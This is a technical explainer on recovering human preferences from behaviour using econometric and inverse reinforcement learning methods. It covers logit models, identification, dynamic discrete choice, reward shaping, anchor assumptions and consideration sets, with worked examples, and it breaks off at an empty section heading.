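# Identifying human preferences from confounded behavior with econometric methods

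## Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

Economists and machine-learning researchers both try to infer what people value from what they do. Both estimate a function that assigns a number to how much a person values each action or outcome. Economists call it a utility function, and machine-learning researchers call it a reward function. The economic work dates back to the Cowles Foundation, an American research institute, in the 1940s, and the machine-learning work began around 2000.

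A choice depends on what a person wants, the options available, the person's beliefs about those options, and circumstances that nobody recorded. Very different combinations of these causes can produce the same behavior. A commuter who takes the bus every morning may like the bus, or may have no car and wrongly believe that the train is slower.

### Who asks, and what they need the answer for

Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to untried policies and whether those policies will leave them better or worse off. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare this work with its machine-learning counterpart and find that the two fields developed much the same mathematics from different starting points.

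Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This works well when somebody can write the reward down, as in chess, where it is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, addresses this by inferring a reward function from observed behavior. The largest published real-world use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the quality of the recommended routes rose by 16 to 24%.

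How accurate the recovered rewards have to be depends on their use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that an engineer who only wants a machine to imitate an expert can use rewards that the expert does not actually hold, as long as the imitation is good. Anyone who wants to know what a person actually wants needs the rewards that person holds, and so does a system that is supposed to help people. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) aims to find behavior that is better than the observed person's own, judged by that person's own preferences. A faithful copy would repeat the person's mistakes, so improving on their choices requires some idea of where those choices went wrong.

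### The random utility model

Both fields rely on the random utility model, which Daniel McFadden turned into a practical tool in the early 1970s. Each option has a systematic value v, which depends on things the analyst can record, such as price or travel time, and a shock ε, which covers everything the analyst cannot see. The person picks the option with the highest v + ε.

The randomness in models of choice has more than one interpretation. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), earlier psychological models treated choice as intrinsically probabilistic. McFadden instead treated the chooser as fully deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance.

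With two options the model yields a simple formula. Write Δ for the value gap v(A) − v(B). The person picks A when ε(B) is no larger than ε(A) + Δ. Now assume that the two shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, under which the chance of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−x)). If ε(A) happens to equal x, the chance that the person picks A is exp(−exp(−(x + Δ))). Averaging over all values of x, with the Gumbel density as the weight, gives

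P(A) = ∫ exp(−exp(−(x + Δ))) · exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)) dx.

The substitution t = exp(−x) collapses the integrand to a single exponential:

P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t · (1 + exp(−Δ))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

This is the logit formula. The University of Chicago course notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) derive it from the facts that the difference between two such shocks follows a logistic distribution and that the largest of several such shocks has a distribution in the same family. With more than two options, the probability of choosing option i is exp(v(i)) divided by the sum of exp(v(j)) over all options.

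The two-option formula can also be inverted to infer preferences from behavior. If P is the share of times people choose A in an observed situation, the value gap is Δ = ln(P / (1 − P)). Adding the same amount to both values changes no choice, and neither does doubling the values and the shocks together. So, as the lecture slides in Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Binary Choice* explain, only differences in value matter, and the analyst has to fix the scale by convention. A gap of 1 means one unit on a scale set by the spread of the shocks, and doesn't measure how much happier A makes anyone.

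The formula also implies something nobody observed, which is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose 70% of people choose A over B, and someone adds a near-copy of A. The logit formula gives A and its copy 41% each and cuts B from 30% to 18%. But if people regard the copy as the same thing as A, B should keep its 30%. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and McFadden later helped develop more flexible models that avoid the problem. It matters for forecasting demand for something new, and McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he wanted to test his method on a transport mode that did not yet exist.

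### Four explanations for one number

Suppose an online service offers two items, A and B, and 70% of users pick A. Here are four ways that could come about.

The most obvious explanation for the 70/30 split is that users saw both items, knew what they were getting, and valued A more on average. The logit formula then gives a value gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and a helpful system would recommend A and keep B available. How firmly it should recommend A depends on what the model's random shocks represent. If they are real differences in taste, as McFadden supposed, the 30% who chose B were right to do so. If they are mistakes, those users would have been better off with A.

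The same 70% can come from a constraint. Suppose the true value gap is zero, so users are indifferent between the items, but 40% of them saw only A. Those 40% all pick A, and the other 60% split evenly, so A's share is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. The helpful response is to show B to everyone, but a system that treated the 70% as a preference for A might hide B from more users. If it hid B from 70% of them, A's share would rise to 85%, which would look like a success.

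Mistaken beliefs can also make choices a poor guide to preferences. Suppose option A is worth 0, and option B is worth 1 when it is good and −2 when it is bad. Users think B is good 38% of the time, so they expect its value to be 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × (−2) = −0.86. With that gap, the logit formula implies that 70% pick A. But B is actually good 80% of the time, so its expected value is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Users who knew this would pick B 60% of the time. In this case, it is better to tell users about B or recommend it, even though most of them currently avoid it.

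Finally, there may be a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the circumstances of a choice and the choice itself. Suppose the order of the list has no effect on what users pick, but half of them are tired, perhaps because they log on late at night, when the service happens to list A first. These users pick A 90% of the time. The other half are rested, see B first, and pick A 50% of the time. A's overall share is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. In the service's logs, placement appears to have a large effect, because A gets 90% when it is listed first and 50% when it is listed second. A designer who moves A to the top for everyone will expect 90% and get 70%. A helpful system would leave the order alone and pay attention to who is tired. The value gap of 0.85 implied by the overall 70% is wrong for both groups, since the gap is 2.20 for tired users and zero for rested ones.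 The logs are not enough to determine whether a tired person's pick should count as what that person wants.

The differences appear once the service changes something. The table shows the share of users who would pick A after each of three changes, assuming that only users in the belief case are wrong about B.

| Explanation | No change | Everyone sees both items | Everyone learns how good B is | Everyone chooses while rested |
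|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Constraint | 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Belief | 70% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Confounder | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

Every entry to the right of the "No change" column is a counterfactual, a prediction of what people would choose under conditions that did not occur. A policymaker or a helpful machine needs counterfactuals, but nobody can observe them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the same difficulty in evaluating job-training programs. An evaluator wants to know how a participant would have fared without the program, but nobody can both take part and not take part. Non-participants are an imperfect comparison because people do not enter such programs at random.

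### Identification

The four explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict exactly the same data. A billion clicks would make the 70% estimate very precise but would not rule out any of the four.

Econometricians distinguish this problem from having too little data. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks, roughly, whether we would know the quantity we are after if we knew everything about the population from which the data come. A quantity is identified when unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. If several values remain possible, they form the identified set. In the example, the value gap between A and B could be 0.85, zero or −0.40, and under the confounder it differs between the two groups of users.

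Identification therefore depends on the kind of data available. Suppose the service also records which item came first. The confounder explanation now predicts a 90/50 split, which the other three explanations, as described, do not. But a new explanation, in which placement sways people and tiredness is irrelevant, fits the richer data equally well. Recording tiredness too would not distinguish between these two explanations, because every tired user saw A first and every rested user saw B first. Separating the two factors requires some tired users who saw B first and some rested users who saw A first, a condition Lewbel calls overlap.

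Economists encountered this problem as early as 1915, when Philip Wright examined an apparent demand curve for pig iron that sloped upward, as if buyers wanted more at higher prices. According to Lewbel, Wright recognized it as a supply curve. Demand had been shifting, and each shift had traced another point on the supply curve.

Some questions can be answered from choices even when the reward function cannot be identified. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, defines a feature of a model as identifiable if it is the same in all observationally equivalent versions of the model. Under all four explanations, 70% of users will pick A next month if nothing changes. A service that only wants to stock the right number of each item does not need to know which explanation is correct.

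### Structural models and summaries of behavior

Economists call a model like that stocking forecast reduced-form, meaning that it summarizes behavior without trying to explain what produced it. A structural model represents the preferences, beliefs and constraints behind the behavior. Machine learning makes a similar distinction between imitation learning, which copies what people do in each situation, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function behind what they do.

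A summary of behavior can support some predictions about new policies if the policy has varied enough in the past. Rawat and Rust note that Denmark's car tax rate had varied little. The country has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, as high as 150% for most new vehicles, so a curve fitted to past purchases would include no data from low-tax years.

*Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) estimates a structural model using nearly 39 million observations of Danes keeping and trading cars. An earlier version, *Equilibrium trade in automobile markets* (2019), describes the model. The value of owning a car does not rise as the car ages. Consumers weigh this value against the money a trade would cost, which matters more to them when money is tight. Gumbel shocks represent the other influences on their choices, so the choice probabilities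 take the logit form, and used-car prices adjust until supply meets demand. In a model like this, a tax cut changes what cars cost but not how much people care about newness and money. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes the general aim of structural estimation as finding the objects that stay fixed under the intervention in question.

The researchers used those results to simulate tax policies that Denmark had never tried. They found that the government could collect more revenue by lowering the registration tax. Combining that cut with a higher fuel tax would raise overall welfare, revenue and car ownership, while reducing driving and CO2 emissions.

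In the 2019 version, however, Gillingham and colleagues set the model's parameters to fit the Danish economy in a stylized example, and a similar reform increased CO2 emissions substantially because more people bought cars and the cars were larger. The 2019 reform held tax revenue constant, unlike the later one, so the later result does not strictly contradict the earlier one. Still, closely related models produced opposite predictions about emissions, which any environment ministry would ask about first, and there is no low-tax Denmark to check them against.

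Economists have argued for years about whether such exercises are worth the assumptions they require. Those who favor randomized experiments and similar methods assume as little as possible about behavior and measure the average effect of a change that actually took place. Lewbel observes that such a study by itself cannot show how the effect would differ under even a slightly different policy. Structural modelers can answer that question, but only if their account of behavior is right. Skalse and Abate doubt that any account of human behavior will ever be entirely right, so the question becomes how much damage a given error does. Lewbel thinks researchers should use both approaches, for instance by checking whether a structural model reproduces the effect that a small experiment found. This seems sensible, though that check requires someone to have run the experiment.

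### What can break the tie

Lewbel argues that identification always requires a model, even in an experiment. Three things can narrow down the explanations for the 70%, each in a different way.

The easiest way to rule out an explanation is to make an assumption about the decision maker. Assuming that every user saw both items rules out the constraint explanation. Assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what follows their actions match the true frequencies, rules out the belief explanation. The logit formula is also an assumption of this kind, since a different distribution of shocks would turn the same 70% into a different value gap. Some of these assumptions are reasonable, but the clicks are still consistent with all four explanations, so the answer is only as credible as the assumption behind it.

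Extra data can replace some of these assumptions with facts. A log of what appeared on each user's screen would settle the constraint question by showing whether A gets 70% or 50% of the choices among users who saw both items. Researchers could also survey users about how often they expect B to be good. This requires assuming that users report their beliefs accurately, but that is a weaker assumption than that the beliefs are true.

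The last resource is variation from outside the decision. If the service tosses a coin to decide which item comes first, tired and rested users see each order equally often, so the spurious placement effect disappears and A gets 70% in either position. When randomization isn't possible, economists look for an instrument, an outside event that changes people's circumstances and is otherwise unconnected to their choices. Even randomization requires assumptions, for example that users do not drop out of the data for reasons related to the order they saw. Randomizing the order of A and B also identifies only the effect of order, so it would not reveal that users underrate B.

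## What sequences of choices leave undetermined about rewards

In the example of items A and B, a user made a single choice. Many choices also affect what a person faces next, so they depend on where an action leads as well as on what it is worth now. Dynamic discrete choice is the econometric modelling of repeated choices among a few actions by people who look ahead. Its standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. An old engine costs more to run and may break down. Replacing it is expensive but resets the mileage to zero.

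### The decision problem

The state s is what the analyst can see before each choice, here the mileage since the last replacement. The action a is to keep or replace the engine. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s′ after each action. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much next month counts relative to this month. The analyst wants to learn the reward r(s,a). Zurcher also knew things about each bus that Rust did not, such as an odd noise from the engine. A Gumbel shock for each action represents these unobserved factors, as in the random utility model.

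Let Q(s,a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s, leaving out the current shock. Let V(s) be the value of arriving in state s before the shocks are known. If the shocks average zero and have a scale of one, then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′) | s,a]

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summing over the actions

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The first two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q in place of the logarithm. The soft version is higher, by at most ln 2 = 0.69 when there are two actions, because the person will see next month's shocks before choosing and can take advantage of them. The third line is the softmax rule, which is the logit formula with long-run values in place of immediate ones. The equations have exactly one solution for any given reward function, so each reward function implies one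 set of choice probabilities. Rust estimated Zurcher's costs by guessing them, solving the equations, comparing the implied choices with the real ones, and adjusting the guess.

### Two readings of the same randomness

Machine-learning researchers derived these equations from a different assumption. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, the person randomizes on purpose. Entropy measures how random a choice is. If q(a) is the probability of action a, entropy is −Σ q(a) ln q(a), which is zero when one action is certain and about 0.69 for a coin toss. The person maximizes expected reward plus entropy. In a single state, this means choosing the probabilities q that maximize Σ q(a)Q(s,a) plus the entropy of q. Setting the derivative to zero makes q(a) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), and substituting that back gives a maximum of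 ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)). In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the two models imply the same distribution of states and actions, so they can't be distinguished using data on states and actions alone.

In the economists' model, the entropy term is the average shock for the action a person chooses. Given that the person chose action a, that shock averages −ln P(a|s), and averaging this over all the actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives the entropy. If Zurcher replaced engines at some low mileage only 1% of the time, the model implies that his unseen reasons for doing so averaged 4.6 units of reward.

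Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would care about randomness for its own sake. They mention a 2015 model by Matějka and McKay in which entropy represents the effort of learning about the options, but it covers only one-off decisions. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed another approach that treats departures from the best action as errors. As with the users who chose B, good advice depends on which account is right, since someone could replace an engine early because they heard a noise in it or because they made a mistake.

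Whatever its source, the randomness helps the analyst. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if people always took the best action, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behavior, because every action would tie for best.

### From choice probabilities back to rewards

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to work back from choice probabilities to differences in value. The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller problem than Zurcher's. Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "move", which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9. Staying in state 2 gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives V(1) = 10.94 and V(2) = 11.70. In state 1, the person moves 66.5% of the time. In state 2, they stay 84.4% of the time.

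Now take an analyst who sees only those percentages, and who knows where the actions lead and what β is.

1. The log ratio of two choice probabilities gives a value gap, as it did for A and B, but now the gap is in long-run value: ln(P(a|s)/P(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′). In state 1, moving is worth ln(0.665/0.335) = 0.69 more than staying. In state 2, staying is worth 1.69 more than moving. These are not yet differences in reward. Both actions in state 1 pay nothing, and the whole 0.69 comes from the better prospects in state 2.

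2. An anchor action, whose reward the analyst assumes is known in every state, provides the missing level. Suppose the analyst knows that moving always pays 0. Then Q(s,move) equals β times the value of the state it leads to. By the softmax rule it also equals V(s) + ln P(move|s). Setting the two equal in each state gives V(1) = 0.9 V(2) + 0.408 and V(2) = 0.9 V(1) + 1.856. The solution is 10.94 and 11.70, the correct values.

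3. The rewards follow from r(s,a) = V(s) + ln P(a|s) − β E[V(s′) | s,a]. For staying in state 2 this is 11.70 − 0.17 − 10.53 = 1.00. For staying in state 1 it is 0.

With more states there is one such linear equation per state, and a discount factor below 1 guarantees a single solution. The method avoids solving the whole decision problem again for every guess at the rewards, but Rawat and Rust note that noise in the estimated choice probabilities carries over into the estimated rewards.

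### Why the analyst has to assume something

The analyst needs an anchor because there are more unknown rewards than independent choice probabilities. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behavior supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, one too few per state. The example has four rewards and two percentages. Dividing Zurcher's mileage into 90 brackets gives 180 rewards and 90 percentages.

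This count takes β and the transition probabilities as given. If the person's beliefs about transitions were also unknown, the 90 brackets would add as many as 16,020 unknowns. Economists usually avoid this by assuming rational expectations, which lets them estimate the beliefs from the observed transitions.

The missing numbers correspond to a specific family of reward functions. Attach any number h(s) to each state and define

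r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′) | s,a] − h(s).

This changes every Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − h(s). The shift is the same for all actions in a state, so the choice probabilities don't change. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that a change of this form, for some h, is essentially the only way two reward functions can differ and still produce the same choices with the same transitions and discount factor. Cao and colleagues give the equivalent result for maximum-entropy models: for any long-run values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behavior.

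Machine-learning researchers call this change reward shaping, after a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. With h = (0, 5) in the example, moving from state 1 to state 2 adds 4.5 to the person's reward now and subtracts 5 one period later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later 5 is worth 4.5 now, so the two amounts cancel and the change gives the person no added reason to move or to stay.

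All four reward functions in the table produce the original behavior, in which 66.5% move out of state 1 and 84.4% stay in state 2. The last two columns give the predicted share that moves out of state 1 after each of two changes.

| Reward function | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 | "Move" stops working in state 1 | "Move" is removed in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 61% |
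| Shaped with h = (0, 5) | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −5 | 99% | 61% |
| Anchored on "staying pays 0" | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 | 99.99% | 61% |
| Log of the choice probabilities | −1.09 | −0.41 | −0.17 | −1.86 | 67% | 61% |

Suppose "move" stops working in state 1, so that both actions leave the person where they are. Under the true reward, the person is indifferent and picks "move" half the time. Under the shaped reward, the reward for "move" is still 4.5 higher than for "stay", so the person picks "move" with probability exp(4.5)/(1 + exp(4.5)), or 99%. We can't tell from the original data which prediction is correct.

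In terms of the loan, the person now gets 4.5 for each attempt to move and never has to pay it back. If the payment depended on arriving in state 2, a failed attempt would bring nothing and the prediction would return to 50%. The 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues covers that version, in which the bonus depends on where the person ends up, and the equivalence then holds in every environment. But a table of rewards by state and action averages over destinations, and the original behavior does not show how much of the 4.5 is for attempting to move and how much is for arriving.

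### Good and bad anchors

Kang calls the anchor a normalization because it fixes the level of the rewards without ruling out any preferences. Rawat and Rust consider it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that an anchor doesn't stop the model from fitting the observed behavior, but the third row of the table illustrates Rawat and Rust's concern. Setting the payoff of staying put to zero is wrong by just 1 unit in one state, yet it leads to a prediction of 99.99% where the truth is 50%. The long horizon magnifies the error, because an extra 1 per period forever is worth 10 when β is 0.9. The assumption seems natural because staying put looks like doing nothing.

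Rust's bus study used assumptions that are easier to defend. In Rust's model, replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage, and the running cost of a fresh engine is set to zero. With n mileage brackets, the constant replacement cost gives n − 1 restrictions and the zero running cost gives the last of the n needed. If h differed between brackets, the shaped cost of replacement would vary with mileage, so h has to be constant, and the zero running cost fixes its value. The company could check its invoices to see whether replacement costs are constant. They might not be if a worn engine has a lower scrap value.

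*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that knowing the average reward in each state under some fixed rule for choosing actions can serve as the anchor, instead of knowing the reward of a single action. For instance, an analyst could assume that the rewards in each state sum to zero. This assumption is convenient, but it would be false in the two-state example, where the rewards in state 2 sum to 1.

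### Predictions that survive a wrong anchor

Some predictions do not depend on the anchor. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues studied which ones in a 2021 paper. Rawat and Rust conclude from this work that predicted behavior and welfare can be sensitive to the identifying assumptions, but that important classes of counterfactuals are not.

The last column of the table is one example. If people can no longer leave state 2, it becomes slightly worse to be in, and moves out of state 1 fall from 67% to 61%. All four reward functions give the same prediction. The remaining actions still lead where they used to, so the loans still cancel. van der Laan and colleagues prove that this holds whenever options are removed and the transitions and discount factor stay the same.

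They also show that the log of the choice probabilities can be used in place of the reward when comparing two ways of behaving. For example, suppose a person starts in state 1. Ignoring the shocks, moving to state 2 and staying there for good is worth 9 under the true reward, and never moving is worth 0. With the log probabilities as rewards, the two values are −1.94 and −10.94, which are wrong individually but still differ by 9.

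A fixed bonus for an action is also safe, because adding the same known amount to r and r_h leaves them differing by the same h. A percentage change in one action's payoff is unsafe because it can affect behavior differently under the two rewards. Halving the payoff from moving would change nothing under the true reward, where that payoff is zero, but it would cut moves out of state 1 from 67% to 62% under the shaped reward.

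So an analyst with a doubtful anchor could still predict how Zurcher would respond to a fixed subsidy for new engines, given a way to convert dollars into units of reward. But the analyst could not safely predict his response to engines that wear out more slowly, because those would change the transitions, much as the broken "move" did.

### Other ways to pin down the rewards

In some settings, one choice has a reward that can plausibly be fixed in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialized fiction, who decide after each episode whether to go on. Lee and colleagues assume that quitting has a reward of zero and that nothing follows it, so its long-run value is zero in every state. The value of each state can then be calculated directly from the probability of quitting there, as V(s) = −ln P(quit|s). If 5% of readers quit after an episode,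 being at that point in the story is worth 3.0 units more than quitting. Fixing the reward for quitting let Lee and colleagues estimate rewards with neural networks that took the chapter text as input. They concluded that a publisher could earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. The assumption of a constant zero reward would fail if quitting felt worse after a cliffhanger than after an ending, or if readers had better things to do at some hours than at others.

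Another approach restricts what the reward can depend on. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced, trains a network to distinguish expert behavior from imitations and splits the network's score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that even when training succeeds perfectly, the score equals only the log of the choice probabilities, which the analyst could have estimated directly. The split recovers the reward if the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and some further conditions hold. In the two-state example, such a reward would make the log odds of moving out of state 1 equal to the log odds of staying in state 2, because the actions would differ only in where they lead. The log odds are 0.69 and 1.69, so the data reject the restriction here, though often they could not.

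The analyst can also observe the same preferences in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior in two environments with sufficiently different transitions, or observing two people with the same rewards but different discount factors, identifies the reward up to a constant. In the example, it would be enough to watch the person in state 1 after "move" stopped working. The person would pick "move" half the time, which rules out the 4.5.

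*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that an analyst can check. For each action, T₁ and T₂ are the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. The analyst puts I − β₁T₁ and I − β₂T₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stacks the results for all actions. The rewards are identified up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. There are 2n unknown long-run values, n in each environment, and the required rank is one less because no behavior can reveal the constant. In the two-state example with and without the broken "move", the rank is 3, so the rewards are identified up to a constant.

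Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed. But in real environments, the state may include something that evolves regardless of anything else in the model, such as the weather, and then no number of environments is enough to determine the reward. A bus manager may enjoy sunny days, but replacing engines does not change the weather, so the enjoyment never affects the manager's choices. For the same reason, a wrong estimate of it does not make predictions of behavior worse, though it would matter to anyone asking how much better off the manager is when the sun shines.

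Predicting behavior in a new environment can therefore require less than full identification. In one simulation, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two environments with different amounts of fluctuation gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. Every reward function that fit both environments still predicted the right behavior in a third, where the fluctuations were far larger. The reward was fully identified under the assumption that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities, including sales and investment.

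All of this requires the preferences to be the same in both environments, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but much harder to establish for two bus companies, or for a patient person and an impatient one. The environments must also differ enough, because two that are nearly alike can satisfy the rank condition and still leave the rewards poorly determined in practice. Rolland and colleagues note that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated transitions, so they give a stricter test that allows for such errors.

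### Patience

The methods for a single environment assume the discount factor is known, but it can't be inferred from behavior alone. The forward-looking person in the first row of the table behaves exactly like someone who cares only about the present (β = 0) and whose rewards are the log probabilities in the last row.

Rawat and Rust report that Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 how certain restrictions on rewards also identify the discount factor if people have rational expectations. In the two-state example, suppose the analyst knows that staying in state 1, moving from state 1 and moving from state 2 all give the same reward, but doesn't know the reward for staying in state 2.

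Staying in state 1 and moving from state 2 both lead to state 1, so they have the same long-run value Q. People in state 1 stay 33.5% of the time, and people in state 2 move 15.6% of the time. Since V(s) = Q(s,a) − ln P(a|s), state 2 must be worth ln(0.335/0.156), or about 0.762, more than state 1. In state 1, moving and staying give the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead, so the log odds of moving, 0.686, must equal β times 0.762. This gives β = 0.90. If moving actually reduced the immediate reward slightly, the analyst would mistake that reduction for impatience.

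### Confidence intervals and neural rewards

Older methods usually assume that the reward is a simple formula with a few unknown coefficients. If the formula is wrong, the estimates are biased, and the confidence intervals do not account for this bias. Flexible machine-learning methods avoid this assumption but generally do not provide valid confidence intervals.

van der Laan and colleagues provide intervals that remain valid with flexible methods. They first estimate the choice probabilities and transitions with machine learning and compute the quantity of interest, such as the gain from a new policy. They then add a correction based on how sensitive that quantity is to errors in each estimate, which removes the main part of the bias. The intervals are valid in large samples if the first-stage estimates are accurate enough and every action has a reasonable chance of being chosen in every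 state. For questions whose answers do not depend on the anchor, this covers the main statistical problem. For the rest, the interval shows how precise the answer is if the anchor is right.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) focuses on problems with too many states to list. Its method, GLADIUS, trains a neural network to represent Q, requiring it to predict the observed choices and satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action. The Bellman equation is hard to enforce because the data show only one next state after each choice. Squaring the gap between Q and that single outcome mixes real errors with chance variation, which more data does not remove. GLADIUS therefore uses a second network to estimate the average outcome and subtracts the part due to chance. It does not need to model the transition probabilities.

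Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS converges to the correct Q under their assumptions. In simulations of the bus-engine problem, including one with very many states, it matched or outperformed existing methods. But in a simulation, the researchers write the reward function themselves, so they know the anchor is correct. Given the choices from the two-state example and the assumption that staying has a reward of 0, GLADIUS would converge on a reward of 9 for moving out of state 1.

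An anchor can also come from data. Van der Laan and colleagues show that if someone has recorded the actual rewards from actions chosen by a known rule, their average in each state can replace the assumed value. For Zurcher's buses, the company's repair bills might have provided this anchor, given a way to convert dollars into units of reward.

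## Separating preferences from the options people had

In the models so far, the analyst has to supply the set of feasible actions in each state s, which Rawat and Rust write as A(s). This was easy in Zurcher's case, because he could always keep an engine or replace it. But a shopper facing forty brands of cereal probably looks at only a few. If the analyst assumes that the shopper chose among all forty, any brand the shopper overlooked, could not afford or found out of stock will look like one they disliked.

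*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The store has two packs. The cheaper one contains more peanuts, but the shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging. If the robot assumes the shopper compared both, it will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

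### Why shares are not enough

The options a person actually noticed and weighed are called the consideration set. If π(C) is the probability that a person considers the set C, and P(A|C) is the probability of choosing A from that set, then the observed share of A is

P(A) = Σ π(C) · P(A|C), summing over the sets that contain A.

Suppose everyone considers option A, some or all of them also consider option B, and 10% choose B. Everyone may have considered B and 10% preferred it, or 25% may have considered it and 40% of those preferred it. We can't tell these cases apart from B's share alone. With ten options, there are 1,023 possible consideration sets but only nine independent choice shares from which to estimate how common each set is.

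Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, found that the car insurance deductibles chosen by more than three in four households could be explained only if those households had considered a limited set of options.

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, divide the main solutions into two groups. "Integrating over" means keeping the sum above and estimating π. "Differencing out" means finding a comparison in which the unknown sets cancel. For example, if someone bought tea one week and coffee the next, and their consideration set was the same in both weeks, that set must have included both drinks. The logit formula then has the same denominators for "tea, then coffee" as for "coffee, then tea", so the odds between the two sequences depend only on how the values of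 tea and coffee changed between the weeks. This comparison can show how people respond to prices, but it can't show a constant liking for tea, which also cancels.

### Variables that shift attention

If something affects whether people notice an option but not how much they value it, any effect it has on sales must come from attention. *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry* (Goeree, 2008) uses advertising this way. The top 15 firms introduced about 200 new computers a year in the late 1990s, so buyers were unlikely to know them all. In Goeree's model, advertising affects the chance that a household knows about a computer, but not how much the household values it. That chance also depends on the household's media habits and how long the computer has been on sale.

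Goeree estimated that the median markup on computers was 15% of the price, compared with 5% under a model that assumed every buyer knew every computer. Buyers who have not heard of a rival product can't switch to it when prices rise, so firms have more market power than the full-information model implies. A researcher using that model could also attribute an unadvertised computer's low sales to low quality.

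The weak point is the assumption that advertising affects only awareness. Dubé, Morozov and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search*, tested this by randomizing which ads people saw in a simulated online store. The ads changed beliefs about price and quality, even when the ad text mentioned neither. Visibility explained most of the ads' effect on shopping, but changes in beliefs explained a significant share.

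Display position may also affect which options people consider without changing their preferences. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used an experiment in which the travel site Expedia randomized the order of its search results. Position affected which results people looked at, but not what they bought once they had looked. This is good evidence that position doesn't change how much people value an option they have examined.

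It is less clear why people look at the top results. They may want to avoid scrolling, or they may expect the best options to come first. Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, separated these explanations by telling some participants that the order was random. Any preference those participants showed for the top positions should reflect only the effort of scrolling. Other participants got used to lists that generally put better products first. These participants kept favoring the top after the researchers switched to a random order without telling them.

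The distinction matters for predicting the effects of a change in a platform's rankings, because people can learn to distrust the top of a list but scrolling takes the same effort as before. Fong and colleagues simulated a platform that moved the worst products for each consumer into the top two positions. They estimated a 3.3% loss in consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay, when they attributed the whole position effect to effort, but the estimate fell to 0.84% when they allowed for learning.

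### Using asymmetric responses to prices

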